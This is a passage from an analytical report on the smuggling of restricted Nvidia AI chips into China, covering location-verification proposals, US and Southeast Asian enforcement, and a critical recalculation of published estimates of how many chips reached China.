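A smuggler can disconnect the chip. The landmark then gets no reply, which could mean that the chip is in China, broken or in a warehouse. The lack of a reply is still useful if buyers have to account for missing chips. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS require importers, as a condition of import, to prove regularly that their chips are outside China. A broker who had sent 2,400 GPUs to China could not produce that proof, and investigators would know which seller and buyer had handled the GPUs.

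Such a test would have been much harder to fool than the alleged warehouse checks in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server has no key to sign with. It could also narrow down how many of Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs are still in Southeast Asia. It would not detect remote use by Chinese customers, since a chip they rent in Malaysia would pass.

### Nvidia's software and the objections

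In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that monitors its chips and estimates where they are, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. The software could help honest data-center operators manage their equipment, but smugglers would not install it, since installation was voluntary.

Whether Nvidia could meet a legal tracking requirement is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates before Congress were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review story, reports that Nvidia representatives were much more confident in technical talks with Representative Bill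 Foster. Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," but said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account fits with the software Nvidia had already built, though a tool that works for willing customers may not be secure against people trying to defeat it.

Security is a more serious objection, because any feature that lets outsiders communicate with a chip gives hackers something to attack. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued against building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips. That is a good argument against a switch that could disable thousands of GPUs at once, but a location check does not need such a switch. The chip only has to sign a number, and many data-center chips already use signatures to prove they are genuine.

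Operators may also not want to reveal where they keep their equipment. A result such as "within 800 kilometers of Singapore" reveals little, and less than a customs form with a delivery address. More frequent checks from several landmarks would reveal more, including when a company moves or switches off its machines. Lawmakers could limit this disclosure by letting the owner run the test and report only whether each chip passed.

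Chinese officials suspect that tracking would come with other hidden controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and pointed to American proposals to track exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. A location requirement could give Beijing another reason to discourage purchases of licensed Nvidia chips such as the H200. Losing those sales would matter to Nvidia, but that is a weak objection to checking chips in Malaysia that no one may lawfully send to China.

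### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the bill's central requirement. It gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

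The bill would not necessarily require the delay test. Commerce could choose inspections, statements by companies about where their chips are, or signals from the chips themselves. Some of these would be much more useful than others. A company that forges data-center leases would presumably also sign a false statement, and inspections would require many more inspectors than BIS has.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't require surprise ones. Her criticism is reasonable because the Supermicro defendants allegedly used advance notice of an audit to fill warehouses with replicas. She also considers the one-year deadline much too long, although Commerce could act sooner. The requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about chips already in China.

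In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach them. In early December the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not yet law.

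### Trackers in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US agents had already used a simpler method, secretly putting location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought likely to end up in China. People in the server trade told Reuters they knew of trackers in Dell and Supermicro shipments. One shipment in 2024 had smartphone-sized trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging or the servers.

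A tracker can reveal a shipment's route and final warehouse without help from the seller or the buyer. But agents have to pick the right shipment first, and smugglers have learned to look for trackers. Court papers in the ALX case quote one participant telling another to check servers for them. Repacking, which several groups did to hide labels, would also remove a tracker attached to a box. A location check built into the chip would cover every shipment and be much harder to remove.

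### What the transit countries did

Malaysia made the clearest rule change. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia announced that it would require a permit to export, transship or send American AI chips through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that the chips will be misused. These rules allowed Malaysia to punish smugglers under its own trade law.

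It is less clear how well Malaysia has enforced the rule. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs officials to determine whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported, and if so, whether lawfully. If the permit system had recorded most re-exports, the ministry could have answered much of this from its own records, but the permits would not cover chips that left before July 2025.

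Singapore has relied on its fraud laws and on joint work with American investigators, including the 2025 inspection of Megaspeed. After the United States announced its new license rule, two Singapore ministries said they would act against companies that broke Singapore's laws. They also began asking Washington how to preserve "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore has to protect both its reputation with Washington and its business as a trading hub.

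Thailand's response came later and is less specific. Ang quotes the country's vice minister for commerce as saying in November 2026 that Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia had already gone further in one case. At the FBI's request, its officials traced chips bought by Megaspeed and raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026. They found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggests that the chips were never installed there but does not show where they went.

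### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the five-country rule

The United States first tried to license chip sales worldwide. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let close allies buy freely but capped most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, at 790 million TPP each through 2027, unless buyers qualified for special authorizations. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that cap equals about 49,900 H100s, compared with the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

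The rule still had a loophole for smugglers. A single company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. William's order of 2,400 would have exceeded that limit, but two shell companies could have split the order.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency later called the rule a "regulatory disaster" in its Annual Report and said it would have alienated American allies. Some of the objections were fair, since the rule put a heavy burden on many countries with no known smuggling problem. But dropping it without a replacement left the license-free route through Southeast Asia open for another 18 months.

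BIS closed most of that route on November 19, 2026. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement comes from the same regulation as the new data-center control, but it applies whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers.

Firms headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt from the license requirement, though exporters must still report these shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore keep filling data centers in Johor without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but Hao Global was also an American company. A smuggler could set up a Texas parent for a Malaysian front company,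 and BIS would have to rely on the exemption's conditions and the exporter's report to detect it.

BIS introduced this rule better than it did the Diffusion Rule, which gave companies four months' notice. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used that time to rush servers to China. BIS made the new rule's text public on November 16 and put it into effect three days later, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already in transit.

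### Did enforcement move the trade?

If enforcement only moves smuggling, cases should shift to new countries after each measure while the total stays about the same. The known cases fit this pattern loosely. The delays below run from the first alleged activity to the first charges or guilty plea.

| Case | Period | Transit countries | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | October 2022 to July 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia | 34 months |
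| Lui | 2023 to 2024 | Malaysia, Singapore | 34 to 45 months |
| Three brokers | May 2023 to 2024 | Thailand (planned) | 34 months |
| Janford | September 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysia, Thailand | 26 months |
| Supermicro | October 2023 to 2025 | Taiwan, then reportedly Thailand | 29 months |
| Aperia and Luxuriate | November 2023 to February 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia | 15 months |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia, allegedly Canada | 12 months |
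| Keelung | Up to mid-2026 | Indonesia, Japan, Hong Kong | Unknown |

Singapore charged its first three defendants in February 2025, and Malaysia introduced permits that July. The Keelung case almost certainly began later, because it involved B300s, which came to market in the second half of 2025. Its routes avoided both countries. But traders had used Indonesia and Japan before, and one case isn't enough to establish a trend. Thailand appears as a route as early as 2023, before any of these measures, so smugglers had several routes available from the start.

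The clearest example of displacement involves a single shipper, Hsu, who switched to warehouses around New York after BIS detained his goods in Atlanta in February 2025. The order of events is known in this case, and the detention explains the change much better than anything Singapore did that month.

The arrests in Singapore did not noticeably reduce total smuggling. The alleged rush of Supermicro servers and the $1 billion surge in gray-market sales both began about two months later. Demand was growing quickly then, so the arrests may have prevented some sales without stopping the increase.

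The later measures are hard to judge because most cases took one to three years to reach court. At that pace, smuggling that began just after Malaysia's permit rule would usually become public between mid-2026 and mid-2028. The absence of newer Malaysian cases could mean that smugglers left the country, or that investigators have not caught them yet. Cases of smuggling after the November 2026 rule may not appear until late 2027 or later.

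Enforcement also affects which cases become known. When a country starts checking shipments or cooperating with the FBI, it will probably find more smuggling even if the total amount is falling. The timing of Indonesia's raid may reflect when its police started looking more than when the chips arrived.

Prices depend less on court schedules. If smugglers could change routes at no cost, enforcement should not affect what Chinese buyers pay. In the few known purchases from 2026, Chinese universities paid slightly more for H100s than resellers had asked in 2024, and at least twice the typical price for H200s. A100s, however, had become much cheaper. This suggests that some restricted chips had become harder to get, but universities buy in small quantities from local resellers and may pay more than large companies do.

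The five-country rule will be a better test, since it covers most of the usual transit countries. It omits Japan, India and Taiwan, although smugglers have reportedly used all three. It includes Brazil, even though none of the known cases went through there. BIS may have unpublished evidence, or may be trying to block a route before smugglers use it.

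## How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted all the restricted chips in China, because customs officers, prosecutors and reporters see only the shipments they find. Researchers have published three estimates. The first, by Grunewald and Fist for CNAS, covered only 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published shortly after the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, extended that estimate through 2025. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate on April 29, 2026.

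| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,500 to 780,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

All three use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input (such as the number of sellers), calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval can't be more reliable than the ranges the researchers chose for the inputs.

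The estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share so much material. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI used the CNAS range for the number of sellers and got feedback from the people behind both earlier estimates. If the 2024 seller count is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist modeled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy chips in small lots abroad and dealers sell them in China. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 such dealers. Grunewald and Fist thought the true number could be half or double that, and assumed each dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

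For ranges this wide, a sensible middle value is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That gives about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month:

75 dealers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips

The range of sales per dealer affects the estimate most. Its lower end, 17 chips a month, is about 200 a year, the average that Grunewald and Fist found in press reports. If 75 dealers had each sold 200 chips, the total would have been only 15,000. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

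Other evidence supports a figure above 15,000. Gregory Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to the House science committee described eight networks that had each shown The Information evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At the $50,000 per GPU that brokers were charging, those deals alone would come to 16,000 chips. But they don't show how much the dozens of other dealers sold, and the 140,000 figure depends heavily on those sales.

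In the second route, between one and ten genuine cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. The middle values give about 65,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate a 20% chance that both routes operated in 2024, a 75% chance that only the dealer route did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework is wrong.

They also checked the result against online listings. The sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for single cards:

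57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs

This is close to the model's result, but it counts the stock on offer in December 2024, while the model estimates a year's sales. Few listings gave a quantity, and several may have advertised the same chips. Grunewald and Fist called the data "patchy and likely unreliable." They also warned that they had focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties, which would make their estimate too high.

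### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

Aqib Zakaria, the analyst who made the ChinaTalk estimate, ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, which raised the estimate by 30%.

Zakaria's total of 452,000 adds that figure to the CNAS median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The sum counts all of the 2024 chips as H100s, although Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much slower. Epoch AI converts their estimate to about 103,000 H100e, which would lower Zakaria's total to 415,000.

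The interval's lower end, 193,500, is the sum of the low figures for the two years (17,500 and 176,000), and its upper end is the sum of the high ones. This method is correct only if the errors in the two years' estimates always go in the same direction and are equally extreme. If the errors can differ, a very low figure for 2024 will often coincide with an ordinary one for 2025, and the true interval is narrower. Zakaria wrote that every new data point could "wildly alter the estimate."

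### Converting cases into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, one starting with chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other with chips on sale in China. The first uses twelve cases that together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

| Case | Chips | Assumed type | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 50% B200 | 141,000 | 50% |
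| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 80% B200 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia | 10,000 | H100 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | H100 | 5,600 | 2% |
| Eight others | 13,000 | Mostly H100 | 13,000 | 5% |

Many of the chip counts come directly from the sources, but for Supermicro, Aperia and Li Ming, Epoch AI had to work from a dollar value. It turned Supermicro's $2.5 billion of servers into 80,000 GPUs, or $31,250 per GPU. It assumed that half were B200s, and its figures imply that it counted each of these as about 2.5 H100s:

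40,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 2.5 = 140,000 H100e

Other assumptions would also have been reasonable at each step. A server with eight H100s cost about $300,000, or $37,500 per GPU. At that price, $2.5 billion would have bought 67,000 GPUs, and the Supermicro figure would fall by about a sixth. The B200's TPP of 36,000 makes it equivalent to 2.3 H100s. Using that ratio would lower the list's total by about 18,000 H100e. These errors are small compared with the later ones.

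The figure of 1,776 H100s for Hao Global is based on a guilty plea, but it makes up less than 1% of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from allegations and press reports. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed.

### Correcting for false and undetected cases

Epoch AI first lowers the figures in the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. It then cuts every figure by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the total by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has been discovered.

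The calculation is simple enough to do by hand with the middle of each range:

- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 = 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 = 55,500 H100e
- All other cases: 30,000 H100e
- Together: about 191,000 H100e
- After the 20% reduction: 153,000 H100e

At a detection rate of 25%, those 153,000 H100e are a quarter of the total, so the total is 612,000.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Never reported (H100e) |
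|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this side of the estimate, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The hand calculation comes close to all three numbers, which shows that much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. In the central case, three-quarters of the smuggled computing power is in chips that no prosecutor or journalist has described.

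### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI drew partly on studies of other crimes for its central detection rate of 25%. It cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that smuggling through front companies resembles financial fraud more than drug smuggling. It also points out that finding one smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, so detecting a shipment afterward is easier than stopping it.

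That second argument is good, and the Supermicro case illustrates it. The comparison with tax evasion is weaker. Tax agencies can audit a random sample of returns to measure how much cheating their ordinary work misses, but nobody has checked a random sample of exported GPUs to measure undetected smuggling.

The detection rates for other crimes may also be misleading because they count offenders rather than amounts. Investigators who find one fraudster in four may still find well over a quarter of the stolen money, because large frauds leave more traces. Similarly, an order for $2.5 billion of servers is much harder to hide than six cards in a suitcase. If investigators have found most of the large smugglers, they could have found 50% or more of the smuggled computing power, which would put the total near 300,000.

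The long delay between smuggling and prosecution, by contrast, suggests a low detection rate so far. Most known cases took one to three years to reach court, so many schemes from 2025 would not yet have come to light by April 2026, even if investigators eventually find them. Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of the smuggling took place in 2025, so a low detection rate for that year would substantially lower the overall rate.

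Epoch AI's main text gives the range as 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because its numbers better fit a lognormal distribution, the kind Epoch AI uses for its seller counts. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28.3% for the main text's. Using 60% instead of 80% hardly affects the median, but it raises the low-end total in the hand calculation from 191,000 to 255,000.

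### Counting sellers in China

The second side of Epoch AI's model follows the CNAS method, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adding the chips that buyers imported without a dealer. For 2024, Epoch AI uses the CNAS ranges. For 2025, it widens the range for the number of dealers to 20 to 200 because fewer reporters counted them that year.

It also assumes that some dealers could sell at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year in the months after the H20 restriction, to account for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

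Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers. Applying this to the hand calculation for 2024 gives:

117,000 ÷ 0.82 = 143,000 chips

Epoch AI's final estimate for 2024 is higher, at 169,000 chips, partly because very large sellers raise average sales well above those of a typical dealer.

This side gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the simulation multiplies the number of dealers by the sales per dealer, both of which are uncertain, and some runs draw high values for both.

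The contracts that the Financial Times examined are a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in sales over three months to 44,000 H100e. At that rate, dealers would have sold 176,000 H100e in a year, a little over a third of the estimate. The two figures are compatible because the newspaper's was a minimum and did not cover the whole market, but the true total could also be much smaller than 480,000.

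This method can also count a server twice if one dealer sells it to another. The adjustment for imports that bypass dealers only raises the total and does not correct this double counting.

### How the two sides are combined

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so estimates of chips diverted and of chips received are estimates of the same quantity. Epoch AI repeatedly draws one random result from each estimate and averages the two, giving somewhat more weight to the diversion estimate. Because it averages the results rather than adding them, a chip that appears in both estimates is not counted twice.

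The averaging raises the median, however. A weighted average of the two medians would be less than 615,000, yet the published figure is 660,000. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose that each side has only three equally likely results: 200,000, 500,000 and 2 million. The median of each is 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs, with these averages:

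| | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200,000** | 200,000 | 350,000 | 1,100,000 |
| **500,000** | 350,000 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| **2,000,000** | 1,100,000 | 1,250,000 | 2,000,000 |

Five of the nine are 1.1 million or more, so the median more than doubles. One very high result can raise the average much more than a low result can lower it. The same cause produces a much milder effect in Epoch AI's model, which Epoch AI acknowledges.

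Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either side's estimate, because the average is low only when both estimates are low. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are unrelated. But five of the cases appear on both sides, and both estimates rely on the same few newspapers and the same guesses about chip types. If reporters exaggerated the trade, both estimates would be too high.

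Epoch AI could also have combined the two sides by treating them as rival models and choosing one at random for each draw. The median would then have been around 600,000, with a considerably wider interval.

This affects one of Epoch AI's strongest claims, that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. The combined model supports the claim, since only slightly more than 5% of its results fall below that number, but roughly a fifth of the results from the diversion side alone do. The claim therefore depends on the seller counts and the averaging as well as the documented cases.

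### How much depends on Supermicro and Megaspeed

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged 282,000 H100e. The effect of changing the assumptions about them is easy to see if the detection rate stays at 25%:

| Assumption | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Everything alleged or missing reached China | 902,000 |
| Middle of both ranges | 612,000 |
| Middle of the Supermicro range, no Megaspeed chips | 434,000 |
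| Only $510 million of Supermicro servers, no Megaspeed chips | 188,000 |

The figure in the last row is probably too low. The $510 million covers only about three weeks, and the indictment alleges that "most of the servers" the Southeast Asian buyer ordered went to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity. Bloomberg identified the buyer as a Bangkok company, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so a little-known company could hardly have been using that much.

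The evidence on Megaspeed has weakened since Epoch AI published its estimate. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one." If that is right, few or none of the 50,000 chips reached China, and the total in the hand calculation falls by 178,000 H100e.

Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has an interest in the result. Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 still seems right, but the lower half is now more likely than it was in April.

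### What later cases would change

A newly discovered case from 2024 or 2025 should usually change the estimated total less than one might expect, because Epoch AI already allows for undetected smuggling, which included the new case. Adding the case to the list and dividing again by the assumed 25% detection rate would imply that three more like it remain hidden. That is sometimes right, but the discovery is also evidence that the detection rate is higher than 25%.

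| Development after April 2026 | Status | Likely effect on the total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Willy Sun's plea in the Supermicro case | Admitted | Up: the diversion is better established, though not its size |
| Nvidia's statement that it found "substantially" all Megaspeed chips | Company statement | Down, by up to 178,000 H100e |
| Charges that Shuwei Shao helped send servers to China for Megaspeed | Alleged | Up, if the servers were not among Megaspeed's own imports |
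| Charges covering 917 servers from Aperia | Alleged | Slightly down: about 7,300 GPUs instead of 10,000 |
| Greg Lui's alleged $300 million of servers | Alleged | Slightly up: about 8,000 H100s |
| The 74 servers in the Keelung case | Alleged | None if they were shipped in 2026 |

Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. The companies reportedly moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If half were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for Supermicro, the 240,000 chips would amount to about 420,000 H100e, more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips.

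Even these 240,000 chips would not necessarily raise the estimated total. After the same 20% reduction, they would raise the known amount in the hand calculation from 153,000 to about 490,000 H100e, but the total could still be 612,000 if the detection rate were 80%. In that case, the report would have revealed most of the chips that Epoch AI had assumed were undetected. It is also unclear how many of the chips were bought by Megaspeed, how many went to China before 2026, and whether other cases already include some of them.

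### Evidence from trade data

A later Epoch AI analysis, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, uses customs records rather than evidence from brokers or prosecutors. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap. A smuggler has much more reason to hide a server when it leaves Malaysia than when it arrives in China, because Chinese law doesn't ban these chips. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers whose papers described them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story. If such a shipment got through and the buyer declared it correctly in China, it would create this kind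 of gap.

But trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. A Malaysian-made server that travels through Singapore could appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained chips that need no export license.

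If smuggled servers account for the whole gap, it represents about 100,000 GPUs at $31,250 each, or about 145,000 H100e with the average mix of chips in Epoch AI's estimate. A total of only a few tens of thousands would then be hard to believe, but the range would otherwise remain wide. The total would be 290,000 H100e if half of all smuggled chips appeared in these records, and 1.45 million if a tenth did.

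### A higher estimate and Nvidia's position

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a much larger estimate. It believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, which could be up to 1.5 million GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* (November 2026).

The number of GPUs that 1.5 gigawatts could run depends on how much electricity each one needs, including its share of the server and cooling. If the 80,000 GPUs in the Supermicro case needed 100 megawatts, each used 1.25 kilowatts, and 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million. Even if all were H100s, that would be nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate. If a large share were Blackwells, the total would be over 2 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. At $31,250 each, the chips would have cost about $37 billion, roughly 15 times the value of the servers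 in the largest indictment.

The two figures differ partly because SemiAnalysis's includes most of 2026. Even so, smuggling would have had to grow very quickly for both central estimates to be right.

Nvidia disputes that smuggling is significant, though its position has shifted. In 2025 it said it saw no evidence of diversion, but by October 2026 it was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, Tom's Hardware reported.

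Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia could describe smuggling on that scale as a minor part of its business, but 3% was also about as much as xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time. Nvidia is better placed than any outside researcher to narrow the range of the estimate, because it knows the serial numbers of the GPUs it has sold and who first bought them.

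### What the estimates leave out

The three smuggling figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates those separately at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and considers this estimate even less certain than its smuggling estimate.

The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude the B300s in the Keelung case, if those went to China in 2026, and any change in smuggling after Washington began licensing the H200. Epoch AI's list covers only allegations from 2024 and 2025. Earlier smuggling was probably much smaller, but Lui and ALX allegedly shipped chips in 2023.

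All three estimates count chips that arrived in China, whether or not they still work. GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 training run had faults at a rate of about 6% per year, and the share that breaks permanently should be lower. Smuggled chips may fail more often because of rough transport, though repair shops can fix some of them.

The totals also don't show how many of the chips are in the same cluster. A developer can train a large model on 10,000 GPUs in one data center, but not on the same number spread among hundreds of universities and small companies. Both count equally in the H100e estimates. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how much of the smuggled hardware can be used in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service it.

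## What the controls did to China's computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. People who think the controls failed tend to cite this figure. Even with the smuggled chips, China held only about 8% of the world's AI computing power, which is the figure that people who think the controls worked tend to cite.

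### The two readings

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Chinese factories can't replace what Nvidia would sell. When the Trump administration announced it would allow H200 sales, McGuire calculated that three million H200s would exceed everything China could make at home until 2028 or 2029. On this view, smuggling leaves most of the restriction in place. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI puts the computing power of Google's custom chips at almost 4 million H100e, about six times the median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. Epoch AI considers smuggling unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the American cloud companies.

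Nvidia holds the opposite view. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and thousands of engineers who find and fix faults in its software. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI GPU market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-center market.

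Other critics argue that the controls hid chip purchases. Purchases that would have appeared in Nvidia's accounts now go through shell companies, brokers and foreign data centers. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls, though they want stricter enforcement, not legal sales. Nvidia can't easily argue that the controls hid many purchases, because it dismisses smuggling as insignificant.

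### The smuggled share

The calculation starts with the chips that China imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI writes that the alleged smuggling cases, which add up to 282,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of that supply:

282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.13 million H100e

Since "a quarter" is a rounded figure, the supply could easily be 1.1 to 1.2 million. With 1.15 million, the median estimate for smuggling gives:

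660,000 ÷ (1,150,000 + 660,000) ≈ 36%

The same source puts the median at 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the world total was about 22 million H100e.

| Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) | Total in China (H100e) | Smuggled share | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.44 million | 20% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.81 million | 36% | 8% |
| 1.6 million | 2.75 million | 58% | 13% |

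Smuggling was a useful supplement to China's computing power by low estimates, and by high estimates it supplied more than all other sources combined. Even by the high estimates, China had only about an eighth of the world's computing power. The amount smuggled therefore matters much more to China's own supply than to how China compares with the rest of the world.

ChinaTalk counted the legal and domestic chips separately and got a higher figure, 1.36 million H100e. Combining that figure with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips gives a smuggled share of 33%. Nearly half of the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count are H20s, so the smuggled share would be lower if the H100e unit accounted for memory speed.

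A Chinese government speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. This allows a rough check of the 1.81 million H100e above. The speech's total is close to that, at about 1.6 million H100e, if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. It is also unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips.

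### What China might have bought without controls

The share of chips that were smuggled doesn't show how many chips the controls kept out. For that, one has to imagine what China would have bought freely. Nvidia told investors in August 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. Suppose that China had kept that share, that its share of computing power matched its share of revenue, and that Nvidia made about 60% of the world's 22 million H100e:

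22 million × 60% ≈ 13.2 million H100e from Nvidia

13.2 million × 20% to 25% ≈ 2.6 to 3.3 million H100e for China

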